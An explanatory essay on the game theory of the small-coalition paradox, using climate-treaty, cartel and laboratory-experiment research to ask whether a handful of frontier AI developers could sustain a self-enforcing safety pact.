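# Frontier AI developers and the small-coalition paradox

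## What the small-coalition paradox is

The small-coalition paradox is a result in game theory about voluntary agreements to protect something everyone shares, such as the climate. The agreements that last tend to have few members, and those with many members tend to achieve very little. Nordhaus (2015) named the paradox in *Climate Clubs* after reviewing research on climate treaties, which almost universally found that coalitions of countries are "either small or shallow".

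Most of that research concerns the world's roughly two hundred countries, whereas only three to six companies, depending on how one counts, build the most capable AI systems. The paradox is partly a problem of large numbers, so these companies might be able to keep a kind of safety pact that two hundred countries could not. How much their small number helps depends on which half of the paradox one means, and a very simple game is enough to separate the two.

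### Public goods and free-riding

Economists classify goods by whether anyone can keep others from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of each combination. An oil reserve is a private good because its owner can keep others out and the oil can run out. Academic journals are a club good because a publisher can lock readers out, but one reader does not use up an article for the next. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because they are open to all and can run out. A stable climate is a public good because no one can shut a country out of it and one country's benefit takes nothing from another's.

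Free-riding, as Nordhaus defines it, means receiving the benefits of a public good without contributing to the costs. A country that keeps burning coal gets the same climate as the neighbours that stopped. A government can tax or ban coal within its own country, but nobody has that power over countries, because states are sovereign and a treaty binds only those that consent to it. Nordhaus blames free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases.

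AI safety may be a good of this kind because, as Blomquist and colleagues argue, everyone shares the benefits of safer systems while the company that makes them safer bears the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the same free-rider problem within the industry, where an AI accident comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could make the public lose trust in every developer, no matter which one caused it.

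### What makes an agreement stable

If no outside authority enforces an agreement, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning it lasts only while each member prefers to stay. The usual test comes from the theory of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price, while the rest take that price as given and sell as much as suits them. The outsiders always earn more than the members because they get the high price without cutting their own output. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, writing that a merger's promoter gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

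Why doesn't every member leave, then? Because leaving moves the price. When a firm quits, the cartel is weaker and the price falls, so the firm may earn less outside the smaller cartel than it did inside the larger one. This gives two conditions:

- Internal stability: no member gains by leaving, once it takes into account what the remaining members will do.
- External stability: no outsider gains by joining.

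A coalition that meets both conditions is stable. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. Their proof starts with a cartel of one firm and adds firms one at a time for as long as the next firm gains by joining. This process must eventually stop, and the cartel is stable when it does.

The cartel may stop growing early, though. In their worked example, the only stable cartel has three firms in any industry of four or more, however large. This was the original form of the small-coalition paradox, which was later applied to treaties.

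### The restrain-or-not game

Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, set out what is probably the simplest version for a public good. Each of N players either restrains or does not. A player that restrains loses c and gives every player, itself included, a benefit b. If k players restrain, each of them ends up with kb − c, and each of the others with kb.

Two assumptions make this a dilemma. The first is that b is smaller than c, so no player restrains on its own. (If b were larger, each player would restrain whatever the others did.) The second is that c is smaller than Nb, so everyone is better off if all restrain than if none do.

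Players first decide whether to join a coalition. The members then choose whatever is best for them as a group, and the outsiders choose last. Outsiders never restrain, because b is less than c. A coalition of k members restrains only if each member at least breaks even, which requires kb to be at least c, so the coalition needs at least c/b members.

Suppose b is 2 and c is 5, so that c/b is 2.5, and suppose there are five players.

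| Members | Does the coalition restrain? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | Yes | 5 | (none left) |

All five would prefer the bottom row to the top one. But a member that leaves the coalition of five goes from 5 to 8, because the other four continue their restraint without it. A member that leaves the coalition of four goes from 3 to 6. No member leaves the coalition of three, because the remaining two would no longer find restraint worthwhile, all restraint would end, and the leaver would drop from 1 to 0. No outsider joins it either, because joining would take the outsider from 6 to 3.

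Three is the only stable coalition size at which anyone restrains, and in general that size is c/b rounded up. Even this much cooperation isn't guaranteed, because, as Kováč and Schmidt point out, the game also has trivial equilibria in which so few players join that nobody restrains, and one more member wouldn't change that.

The calculation did not use the number of players, N, but N strongly affects how much the pact achieves. When k players restrain, the total gain is k(Nb − c), so the pact captures a share k/N of what full cooperation would bring. A pact of three captures 60% of that gain when there are five players, but only 1.5% when there are two hundred.

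The game does not determine which three players sign, because the players are identical. Barrett (1998), who analysed a slightly more general version in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, observes that the decision to join is a game of chicken: each player wants the pact to exist but wants the others to join it. If the players decide one after another, the early ones all decline, and the last three sign because they know that nothing will happen without them. In the five-player example, the first two players refuse and get 6 each, while the three signatories get 1 each. This is awkward for any industry in which a company can credibly announce early that it will not take part.

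### Two claims in one paradox

The paradox bundles together two claims that usually travel as one.

The first is that the stable size does not grow with the number of players. This was the main finding when economists applied the cartel analysis to pollution. Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but include only a few countries. The version published in 1993 adds that members can enlarge the coalition by using their gains to pay others to join, if some countries commit themselves. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two different models and found that self-enforcing agreements barely improve on having none when many countries share a resource.

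This claim is much weaker when N is small. Because c is larger than b, the stable coalition in the restrain-or-not game always has at least two members. Two members are 1% of two hundred players, but a third of six and two thirds of three. With three players and c/b at 2.5, as above, everybody joins.

The second claim is that broad agreements are stable only when their members gain little from them. For everyone to join, each player has to believe that the pact would collapse without it. A coalition of N − 1 must therefore be unwilling to restrain itself, which requires (N − 1)b to be less than c. Each player's gain from full cooperation, Nb − c, is then less than b, the benefit it gets from one other player's restraint.

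That ceiling is the same for three players as for two hundred. With three players, b at 2 and c at 5, all three restrain and each gains 1. If restraint becomes less burdensome and c falls to 3, full cooperation would give each player 3. But two members are now enough to make restraint worthwhile, so the third can leave and gain 4 while the two that stay gain 1 each. The pact loses a member because restraint has become less burdensome. The players are still better off in total than before (6 against 3), but they don't reach full cooperation.

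Barrett likewise concludes that what counts as a small number depends on the problem. For some problems even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation, and for others two hundred are few enough. In one of his examples, there are 150 countries, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 149. Every country joins, and each bears a cost of 149 for a total benefit of 150, so the treaty leaves each only 1 better off. (The example is exactly on the boundary, and full participation depends on Barrett's assumption that a coalition doesn't restrain when it would neither gain nor lose by doing so.) If the cost were 2.5 instead, full cooperation would leave each country 147.5 better off, but only three would restrain.

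So a small N weakens the first claim but not the second. The difficulty disappears only with two players, because either player's departure then ends the pact.

An agreement can also gain little because the players would have acted without it. Kolstad and Toman, whose 2005 survey of climate economics used the name "The Paradox of International Agreements", write that a self-enforcing agreement is easiest to reach when the stakes are small, or when the threat is so grave that every country would take strong action alone. Barrett places the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, close to the second case because the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted to impose one unilaterally. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it.

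More complex models mostly give similar results. In *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza let countries choose their emissions and clean-up efforts separately. They found that large coalitions form when cleaning up is cheap, but countries would then do nearly as much without a coalition. Differences between countries do not obviously help either. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes a 2013 result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, in which large coalitions become stable only by including countries that contribute little to the common good.

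The theory predicts that every leading AI company will sign a safety pact whose benefits barely exceed its costs, or one that only asks companies to do what they already planned to do. Full membership by itself therefore doesn't show that a pact achieves more than that.

### Repeated dealings and other ways out

One objection is that the model assumes the game is played once, whereas countries and companies deal with each other for years. In a repeated game, the players can threaten that if anyone abandons restraint, everyone else will abandon it forever. If they care enough about the future, this threat can keep any number of players cooperating.

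Barrett replies that the threat isn't believable. After a defection, all the players, even the punishers, would gain by calling off the punishment and starting again, and they would do so because they can talk to each other. He therefore considers a milder punishment in which the defector must exercise restraint alone for a while as the others take a break. Each of the others then gets b from the defector's restraint, whereas forgiving at once would give them Nb − c. They carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large as Nb − c, which puts the same ceiling on N as before. With five players and the numbers in the table, punishing brings 2 and forgiving brings 5, so they forgive, and everyone can see in advance that they will. With three players, punishing still brings 2 but forgiving brings only 1, so the threat is believable. Barrett also shows that no other strategy does better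 under these assumptions.

Kováč and Schmidt are more optimistic because they change what happens when a country holds out. In the standard game, the others sign a smaller agreement without it. In theirs, the others can wait and negotiate again in the next period, when they expect the full group to join. Holding out then delays the agreement instead of letting the country free-ride on it, so the country has no reason to hold out.

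With the payoffs in the table, if one of five players holds out, the other four can sign at once and get 3 each per period, or wait one period with nothing and then get 5 each per period from the full pact. They are patient enough to wait if they value a payoff in the next period at more than 60% of the same payoff today. With two hundred players the threshold is about 99.5%, because one missing member makes so little difference that it is hardly worth waiting for. This is a second way in which small numbers help, since it is much easier to believe that four companies would hold up a deal for a fifth than that 199 countries would hold one up for the last. The argument depends on the members being able to sign a binding long-term contract. Kováč and Schmidt argue that members would have no reason to dissolve it later even if they could, as long as they expect the same group to be asked again.

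Karp and Simon (2012) argue in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that the consensus that stable coalitions are small rests on examples with particular formulas for costs and benefits. Under other conditions, a large coalition with large gains can be stable even if the game happens only once. Kováč and Schmidt call those conditions very specific. Still, it seems right to treat the paradox as a strong tendency across the models economists have tried, not a theorem about all agreements. The restrain-or-not game in particular allows only full restraint or none, while real players can usually adjust their effort.

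The most reliable solution to the paradox in this literature is to penalize non-members from outside the game, for example through trade. In Nordhaus's simulations, the only stable climate coalitions without sanctions on non-members did very little, but modest tariffs on imports from non-members could support a large coalition with deep emissions cuts. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and Barrett credits these restrictions with deterring free-riders.

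All of this theory is about sovereign states, and Barrett warns against applying it to companies without care. Where the law permits firms to cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court can enforce, so their agreement needn't be self-enforcing. Where the law forbids cooperation, firms may be unable to negotiate openly, which makes it harder to assume that they will find the plan that is best for them jointly. A pact among AI developers could fit either case, depending on what competition authorities allow and whether a government is willing to back it.

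## The same game with three, five and two hundred players

The restrain-or-not game doesn't allow partial effort, but a company can run more or fewer safety tests and hold back a model for a week or a year. The standard model of environmental treaties lets each player choose how much effort to make. In this model, it matters a great deal whether there are three players or four.

### Why the stable pact has three members

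Each of N identical players chooses an effort q, and Q is the sum of their efforts. A player's payoff is bQ − cq²/2. As before, b is what each player gains from one unit of anybody's effort. But c, which was the whole cost of restraint, now sets how steeply the cost rises. Because the cost depends on the square of effort, a player that doubles its effort quadruples its cost. FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, works through this version in a study of environmental treaties that draws on Barrett.

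A player acting alone raises its effort q until the cost of another unit, cq, equals the benefit it gets from that unit, b. It therefore stops at b/c, so every player makes some effort even without a pact. Each member of a pact of k players counts the benefit to all members, kb per unit, and so chooses kb/c. Outsiders stay at b/c whatever the members do, because an extra unit is always worth b to them.

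Total effort is then (k² − k + N)b/c. After subtracting costs, the payoffs in units of b²/c are:

- k²/2 − k + N for each member
- k² − k + N − 1/2 for each outsider

A member that leaves a pact of k becomes an outsider to a pact of k − 1. Its gain from leaving is (k² − 4k + 3)/2 = (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, which is negative for a pact of two, zero for a pact of three and positive for any larger pact. So the largest stable pact has three members, each indifferent between staying and leaving. Economists usually assume that an indifferent player joins. If indifferent players stay out instead, the pact has two members.

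FAO's example has ten players, with b at 10 and c at 0.25. Without a pact, each player gets 3,800. If two sign, they get 4,000 each and the outsiders get 4,600 each. A third player loses nothing by joining, because it still gets 4,600. Once three have signed, a fourth would get 5,600 by joining, which is less than the 6,200 it gets outside.

Karp and Simon split the decision to join into two steps, which makes it easier to see why the pact stops at three members. First, the newcomer raises its effort to the level of the existing members, and loses by doing so because its earlier effort was the best choice for itself. Then all the members, including the newcomer, raise their effort a little further because they now take one more member's benefit into account, and the newcomer gains from this. In units of b²/c, the loss is (k − 2)²/2, where k is the number of members including the newcomer,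 and the gain is 1/2 whatever the size of the pact. The third member's loss and gain are therefore both 1/2, while a fourth would lose 2 and gain 1/2.

The pact has three members whatever the values of b and c. If safety work became cheaper, everyone would do more of it, but the pact would stay the same size. In the restrain-or-not game, by contrast, the pact could lose a member if restraint became cheaper.

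### What the number of players changes

A pact of three raises the total payoff by 6(N − 2), in the same units. Full cooperation would raise it by N(N − 1)²/2. The pact therefore achieves 12(N − 2)/(N(N − 1)²) of the possible gain, a formula that Karp and Simon also derive. The table compares this share with the temptation, (N − 1)(N − 3)/2, to desert a pact of all the players.

| Players | Share of the possible gain if three sign | Share if only two sign | Gain from deserting a pact of all | The same, relative to each player's gain from full cooperation |
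| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 28% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 5 | 45% | 18% | 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 32% | 12% | 7.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 12% | 4% | 31.5 | 78% |
| 200 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 19,601.5 | 99% |

Full cooperation now requires more effort from each player as the group grows, so the shares fall faster than in the restrain-or-not game, where three members out of five achieved 60%. Under full cooperation, each of two hundred players would make two hundred times its stand-alone effort, while the members of a pact of three only triple theirs. A small pact in a large group therefore lacks most of the players and most of the effort each would make under full cooperation.

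The last column is perhaps the most useful for judging a group of three to six companies. With four players, each gains 4.5 from full cooperation, and a deserter gains another 1.5 while the other three lose 2.5 each. A penalty equal to a third of the gains from cooperating would keep all four in. With five players the penalty has to equal half of those gains, and with two hundred, nearly all of them. Outside pressure could therefore plausibly keep four companies cooperating even if the same pressure would be too weak to sustain a climate treaty.

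Three players would all stay in the coalition without a penalty, but any small extra cost of membership, such as paying for inspections, would make one of them leave. The remaining two would achieve half of the possible gain.

### Other costs and benefits

These results rest on the questionable assumption that each unit of effort is equally valuable however much the others have already done. Damages are often convex, meaning that each further unit of pollution does more harm than the last, so the first units of effort are the most valuable. As the members of a pact do more, the problem becomes less pressing for the outsiders, who cut back. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (Eichner and Pethig, 2013) reports that the stable size in the literature drops from three to two when damages are quadratic. FAO lists a more extreme case, in which each further unit of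 effort brings less benefit but costs the same. No pact is stable in that case, since outsiders can cancel out whatever the members add.

The order of moves also matters when outsiders react to the pact. In the standard model it doesn't, because outsiders choose b/c whatever the pact does. Barrett's 1994 simulations let the pact commit to its effort before outsiders chose theirs, and they produced stable pacts of every size from two members to all. As Eichner and Pethig recount, two 2006 papers, by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis and by Rubio and Ulph, showed that the large pacts depended on countries having zero or negative emissions. If emissions must stay above zero, no stable pact has more than four members.

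A pact limited to four members could include every company in a four-company industry, but these pacts also do very little. Eichner and Pethig add international trade to the model, which makes larger pacts stable again, but they find that total emissions are only slightly lower than with no agreement, however many countries sign. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) explains why. When a pact moves first, its members have a reason to do more, to benefit one another, and a reason to do less, so that outsiders will do more, and the two nearly cancel out.

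The shape of the cost curve matters even more. In Karp and Simon's general version, the size of a stable pact depends on how marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort, rises. If it rises faster and faster, a stable pact has at most two members. If it rises in a straight line, as in the standard model, the pact has three. If it flattens out at high levels of effort, a pact of any size can be stable, including one of all the players. Karp and Simon argue that such flattening is natural when there is more than one technology, as when a country can switch from coal to gas and then to solar power.

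Suppose that marginal cost rises in a straight line up to the effort that a pact of all but one would choose, and less steeply after that. Karp and Simon's condition for a pact of all to be stable is that the slope beyond that point be smaller by a factor of at least (N − 2)². The factor is 4 for four players, 9 for five and about 39,000 for two hundred. A technology could plausibly make the slope four times smaller, but it is hard to imagine one that makes it 39,000 times smaller. With five players, a pact of three would also remain stable, so the players would not necessarily end up in the larger one.

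*Stable International Environmental Agreements* argues that large pacts of this kind achieve almost nothing unless everyone joins. A newcomer joins only if its entry makes the existing members multiply their efforts, so effort drops sharply with each missing member. In one example with a hundred countries, the stable pact has 23 members, and each makes less than 10⁻⁶⁵ of the effort it would make under full cooperation. The problem is much milder in small groups but does not vanish. With a less extreme cost curve from the same paper, the stable size is five, so a group of five players would all join. In a group of six, five would join, and each would make only about 11% of its full-cooperation effort.

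### Unequal players

The players so far have been identical, but companies differ. Finus and McGinty (2015) argue in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* that differences can make stable pacts larger, especially if members can pay one another. Most economists in the field had long believed that differences make stable pacts smaller, because the members that gain least are the first to leave. Finus and McGinty consider payments that give each member what it would get by leaving, plus a share of any surplus. With such payments, a pact can be stable if its total payoff is at least the sum of what each member would get by leaving.

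Suppose there are four players, all with a c of 1. Three have a b of 1, and the fourth has much more at stake, with a b of 5. Without a pact their payoffs add up to 50. Full cooperation would raise the total to 128, but the fourth player would get all of it and the others nothing. Each of the others could get 21.5 by leaving, so without payments they would leave. The fourth player can pay them 21.5 each and keep 63.5, which is more than the 57.5 it would get by leaving itself. All four then stay, and cooperation brings a large gain.

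The more players there are, the more unequal their stakes must be. If one player has a higher stake and the rest are identical, its stake must be at least 4.2 times that of each other player in a group of four, 6.7 times in a group of five, and about 478 times in a group of two hundred. This seems to give small groups a real advantage, but only if one player has that much more at stake and is willing to pay its rivals.

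Finus and McGinty also find that a pact including every player can be stable without payments, sometimes with very large gains, if the players that benefit most from the good can also provide it at the lowest cost. But a company that would lose little by slowing down and cares little about the risk would be asked to do the most for the least benefit, so it would probably leave unless the others paid it.

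### Repeated play

Repeating the game changes the results more than any cost formula does. FAO calculates that when players can adjust their effort, the threat to end cooperation forever after one defection sustains full cooperation as long as players value a payoff in the next period at least half as much as the same payoff today. This holds for any number of players, so two hundred could cooperate as fully as three if they could believe such threats.

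Barrett's objection was that they couldn't. Under his milder punishment, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation depends on the payoffs. FAO reports limits of 67, 88 and 102 players for a case with diminishing benefits and a constant cost per unit of effort. With that combination, no pact is stable if the game is played only once. As the limit rises from 67 to 102, the gains from cooperation fall by more than half, from 0.49 to 0.21 on FAO's scale. So repetition can allow a very large group to cooperate fully, but in these examples the larger groups can do so only when there is less to gain.

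Asheim and Holtsmark are more optimistic in *Pareto-efficient climate agreements*. They prove that when effort is adjustable and players are patient enough, an agreement that achieves the full gains can always survive renegotiation, in a weak sense of the term, so there is no need to choose between a narrow, deep treaty and a broad, shallow one.

In the standard model with five players, full cooperation gives each player 12.5 per period, in units of b²/c. A player that drops to its stand-alone effort for one period gets 20.5, a gain of 8. In the next period, three of the other four drop to their stand-alone effort, while the defector and the remaining player work at full effort. The defector gets 0.5 in that period, 12 less than under full cooperation. Everyone then returns to full cooperation. The three that reduced their effort get 12.5, the same as if they had forgiven the defector, so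 they have no reason to call off the punishment. The remaining player also gets 0.5 and would like to call it off, but it needs the others' consent.

Barrett's limit comes from a punishment in which all the other players stop at once, which greatly reduces their own payoffs in a large group. If only some of them stop, the limit disappears, but players must still be more patient as N grows. In the example, they must value the next period's payoff at at least two thirds of today's. With two hundred players and the same kind of punishment, they must value it at no less than 99.5%.

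The main question is whether the "weak" sense of surviving renegotiation is good enough. It allows a punishment to go ahead as long as some players don't want to stop it. That is plausible if changing the plan requires everyone's agreement, but less so if the players it hurts can offer the others something to stop. Such a deal would be easier to arrange among five companies than among two hundred countries.

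### When the exact number decides

The stability test assumes that when one player leaves, the rest of the pact stays together, which is the best case for the player who leaves. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) drops this assumption. In its model, one player proposes a coalition, and if all the invited players accept, they can't leave. The remaining players then negotiate among themselves, so several coalitions can exist at once. The paper's main example has the same payoffs as the standard model.

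With two players, both join. With three, a player that stays alone knows the other two will team up. It gets 4.5 whether it stays alone or all three join, so all three join, under the usual assumption that an indifferent player joins. With four players, one that commits to staying alone can count on the other three to form a coalition, because three players always do. It gets 9.5 by staying alone and would get 8 if all four joined, so full cooperation fails.

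But then, in a game with five players, all five join. If one stayed out, the other four would split into one and three for the reason just given, and the player that stayed out would get 10.5 instead of 12.5. Under the ordinary stability test, which assumes the other four stay together, it would get 16.5 and would leave.

| Players | Coalitions that form | Best payoff from breaking away | Payoff if all join |
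| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | all together | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 5 | all together | 11 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | 25.5 | 18 |
| 7 | 2 and 5 | 27 | 24.5 |
| 8 | all together | 29.5 | 32 |

The next group sizes at which everyone joins are 13 and 20. This pattern depends on identical players and this particular cost formula, so it doesn't show that five AI developers would agree to a pact and six would not. The mechanism is more general. A player is less tempted to leave if its departure would lead others to leave, and more tempted if the others have good reason to stay together without it. A sixth player can therefore benefit from a stable group of five without joining it.

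When full cooperation fails in this model, the players lose less than in the standard model. Six players that split into coalitions of one and five achieve 80% of the possible gain, compared with 32% for a pact of three in the standard model. Even two hundred players form at most eight coalitions, and their total payoff is more than a third of what full cooperation would bring. If splitting up lost them too much, some player would propose a pact of everyone and the others would accept.

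These better results rest on the assumption that commitments are binding. Ray and Vohra discuss what happens if they aren't. In the group of four, the three that formed a coalition get 5.5 each. Once the fourth has committed to staying out, they could offer it 14 to come back and still keep 6 each. So all four may eventually cooperate, but only after one has stayed out to get a better deal. All four players know that the first to hold out is in the strongest position.

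### When one careless player is enough

Because efforts add up in all these models, a pact that is missing one player can still achieve much of the possible gain. In the standard model, a pact of all but one of N players achieves (N − 2)/(N − 1) of that gain, which is 67% with four players, 75% with five and 80% with six. Such pacts are hard to keep together, however, and of these examples, only the pact of three among four players is stable.

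With a weakest-link good, by contrast, the least careful player sets the level for everyone. Flood protection is an example when each landowner maintains one stretch of a dyke, because if one stretch is low, it doesn't matter how high the others are. If one careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe that affects everyone, safety might be a good of this kind, and a pact among all but one developer might achieve very little.

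But free-riding also works differently. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, point out that identical players don't need an agreement to provide such a good. If the lowest effort replaces total effort in the standard model, a player that does less than the others lowers the level for everyone, including itself, and a player that does more wastes the extra money. If the others choose b/c, the best reply is also b/c. The players would choose the same level jointly, because none of them can enjoy the others' care without matching it. A player therefore gains nothing by deserting, whether there are three players or two hundred.

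There is a catch, which is that any common level between zero and b/c is also an equilibrium. If everyone expects the others to cut corners, everyone cuts corners. A pact can still help here by telling each player what to expect, and it needs no punishments to do so. (This assumes that the players only want to avoid the disaster. If being first also brings a prize, matching the others' care may no longer be the best reply.)

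The free-rider problem returns when players have different interests. Suppose c is 1 for each of four companies, and b is 4 for three of them and 1 for the fourth. The first three would like a level of care of 4, but the fourth is only willing to go to 1, so they all end up at 1. To reach the joint optimum of 3.25, the first three would have to pay the fourth, and each would rather let the other two pay. No system of payments makes a pact of all four stable.

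Yet a single careful company gains by paying the careless one to raise its level to 2.5. The other two then match that level without contributing to the payment. This pact has only two members but achieves 89% of the possible gain. More generally, Caparrós and Finus find that agreements among unequal players fail without payments, and that payments can sometimes make even a pact that includes every player stable. In the 2020 version, they add that stability is most likely when a few players want much more of the good than the rest do, although the gains from cooperating tend to be low in those cases.

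AI safety probably lies between the additive and the weakest-link case. If any developer can cause a catastrophe, but each is unlikely to, the total risk is roughly the sum of the individual risks. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing one. The total risk is then about 3.9%, and it falls to 1% if three of them eliminate their share. If the fourth developer's risk is instead 20%, the same effort by the other three only reduces the total from about 22.4% to 20%. The value of a pact among three of the four depends on how dangerous the missing developer is, and the least careful developer may well be the hardest to sign up.

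## Small groups in experiments and in real cartels

The models so far assume that players calculate correctly and expect others to do the same. Economists have run laboratory experiments on small groups since at least the 1960s, mostly to learn when firms will collude on prices. These experiments usually compare markets of two to five sellers, which is close to the number of frontier AI developers, though they have little else in common with frontier AI.

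### Why four firms are few and six are many

Selten (1973), in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, asked where a small group of competitors ends and a large one begins. His game has three stages:

1. Each firm decides whether to take part in cartel talks, without knowing what the others will decide.
2. Each participating firm proposes a set of quotas, or upper limits on output. The quotas become binding if every firm they cover has proposed the same ones.
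3. All firms, including those outside the cartel, choose how much to produce.

Quotas in this game are binding, so firms cannot cheat. The outcome depends on whether they join the negotiations. The table gives Selten's results, rescaled so that a monopolist would earn 100.

| Firms | Profit per firm without a cartel | Profit per firm if all join | Profit of one firm that stays out | Probability of a cartel |
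| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 44.4 | 50 | 44.4 | 100% |
| 3 | 25 | 33.3 | 25 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 5 | 11.1 | 20 | 25 | 22% |
| 6 | 8.2 | 16.7 | 25 | 1% |

With four or more firms, a lone outsider's profit doesn't depend on how many others there are, because the cartel produces what a monopolist would, however many members share that output. The outsider's best response is to produce half as much as the cartel, which earns it a quarter of the monopoly profit. If every firm joins, they split the monopoly profit, so each member's share shrinks as the number of firms grows. With four firms the share is also a quarter, so the fourth firm has no reason to stay out, but with five it is a fifth, less than an outsider would earn.

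If one of the five firms stays out, the other four still gain from a cartel, since they get 12.5 each instead of 11.1. None of them would leave, because a cartel of three would do no better than no cartel. Selten considers the cartel of four "quite attractive", but he rules it out as a solution because the firms are identical and none has more reason than another to accept the worse role. Instead, he has every firm join with the same probability, which is 53% with five firms and 19% with six. A cartel needs at least four participants in both cases, so five firms have only a 22% chance of forming one, and six firms hardly ever do.

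The sudden drop after four therefore occurs partly because the firms cannot agree on who stays out. A credible early refusal by one of them would solve that problem. Selten also expected the threshold to change with costs and demand, so it need not be five in other industries.

### Markets without agreements

The line between few and many is lower in laboratory experiments. For *Two are Few and Four are Many*, published in a journal in 2004, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran markets with two to five sellers. Each seller chose a quantity, and the price fell as the total rose. They compared total output with the Nash level, at which no seller can gain by changing only its own output. Pairs colluded to some extent, while groups of three produced roughly the Nash level. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least the Nash level.

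Later work supports this pattern. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two new ones with 368 participants. Collusion fell when the number of sellers rose from two to three, and again from three to four. More time doesn't seem to help larger groups collude either. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 periods, pairs slowly learned to collude, but none of the four-seller markets became permanently collusive.

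Selten's firms could sign binding quotas and the sellers in these experiments could not, which probably explains much of why collusion worked with four firms in his model but only two in the laboratory. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that communication, even without binding agreements, raised profits for any number of firms, and that medium-sized groups gained the most. This is encouraging for a group of four or five companies that is allowed to talk.

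The number of sellers may not itself explain why smaller groups collude more. In the usual experiment, adding sellers makes coordination harder but also changes the payoffs. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the two effects. They measured the incentive to collude as the gain from colluding divided by the further gain from cheating on the others. In standard markets this ratio was 0.89 for two sellers and 0.64 for four, and the smaller markets colluded more, as usual. They then changed the payoff formula so that the ratio was 0.64 for two, three and four sellers. Over 20 rounds, the number of sellers no longer affected average output or profit.

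Hanaki and Masiliūnas point to a similar result in Isaac and Walker's (1988) public goods experiments. Contributions fell when groups grew from four people to ten, but not when the experimenters kept each person's return from a contribution the same.

This suggests that counting AI companies is a poor substitute for knowing what each would gain from a pact and from breaking it. Two companies racing for an enormous prize could find restraint harder than five with less to win. However, the markets with constant incentives had at most four sellers, so they can't show that the number of sellers stops mattering in much larger groups.

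### Groups that insist on everyone

The experiments above test whether people restrain themselves without an agreement, while Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people will form one. Their participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 points and said whether they were willing to join an organization whose members had to contribute all their points to a public good. The willing players then voted on whether to set it up, and a single no vote blocked it. Outsiders could keep their points and still benefit from the members' contributions.

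In one version, each point contributed gave every player 0.4 points. After a small fee for running the organization, the payoffs were:

- 20 points each if nobody contributed
- 23.3 for each member and 44 for the outsider if three joined
- 31.5 each if all four joined

Self-interested players should form a group of three, by the same reasoning as in the restrain-or-not game. The fourth player prefers 44 to 31.5, and the other three prefer 23.3 to 20.

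The participants rarely behaved this way. When exactly three were willing, they set up the organization only 23% of the time, so they usually gave up a sure gain. When all four were willing, they set it up 69% of the time, and 94% of the time in the last five rounds. Of all the organizations they formed, 83% included everyone. In a second version, with a return of 0.65, two members were enough to make an organization profitable, but 68% of the organizations still included everyone.

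Overall, the option to form an organization raised the groups' gains from 25% to 51% of the maximum in the first version. The rise in the second version, from 62% to 70%, was not statistically significant. Failed attempts to form an organization may have done some harm in that version. In rounds without an organization, people contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, although this difference was only marginally significant.

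Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unfairness, since the outsider would earn almost twice as much as the members. But the groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so players may also have refused a pact of three to get the fourth player to join later. Kováč and Schmidt's model predicts this kind of waiting. The difference matters for companies, which may not care about fairness but can see the value of holding out for a better deal.

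Either way, insisting on everyone has a cost, because one determined outsider can leave the group with nothing.

This cost is higher in larger groups. In *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2023) ran a similar game with 308 people in groups of four, eight and twelve. They adjusted the payoffs so that an organization containing a given share of the group was equally profitable at every group size. When all but one player were willing, groups of four set up the organization 44% of the time, groups of eight 12% and groups of twelve 28%.

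In groups of every size, about a fifth of participants always voted against an organization that was missing only a small part of the group. At that rate, a group of four has a 59% chance of including at least one such person, a group of eight 83% and a group of twelve 93%. The actual shares of groups that included one were 42%, 77% and 90%.

The vetoes didn't lead the outsiders to join, either. The share of people willing to take part fell as groups grew, and groups of more than four players formed an organization less than 15% of the time. In the published version, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) conclude that organizations "almost never form successfully" in groups of eight or twelve.

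This is probably the most direct evidence that a group of four has an advantage over a slightly larger one, and the advantage doesn't come from payoffs. But it depends heavily on the unanimity rule. A safety pact would not give every signatory a veto if it took effect once four of six companies had signed, though a company that disliked the terms could still decline to sign.

### Weakest-link games and newcomers

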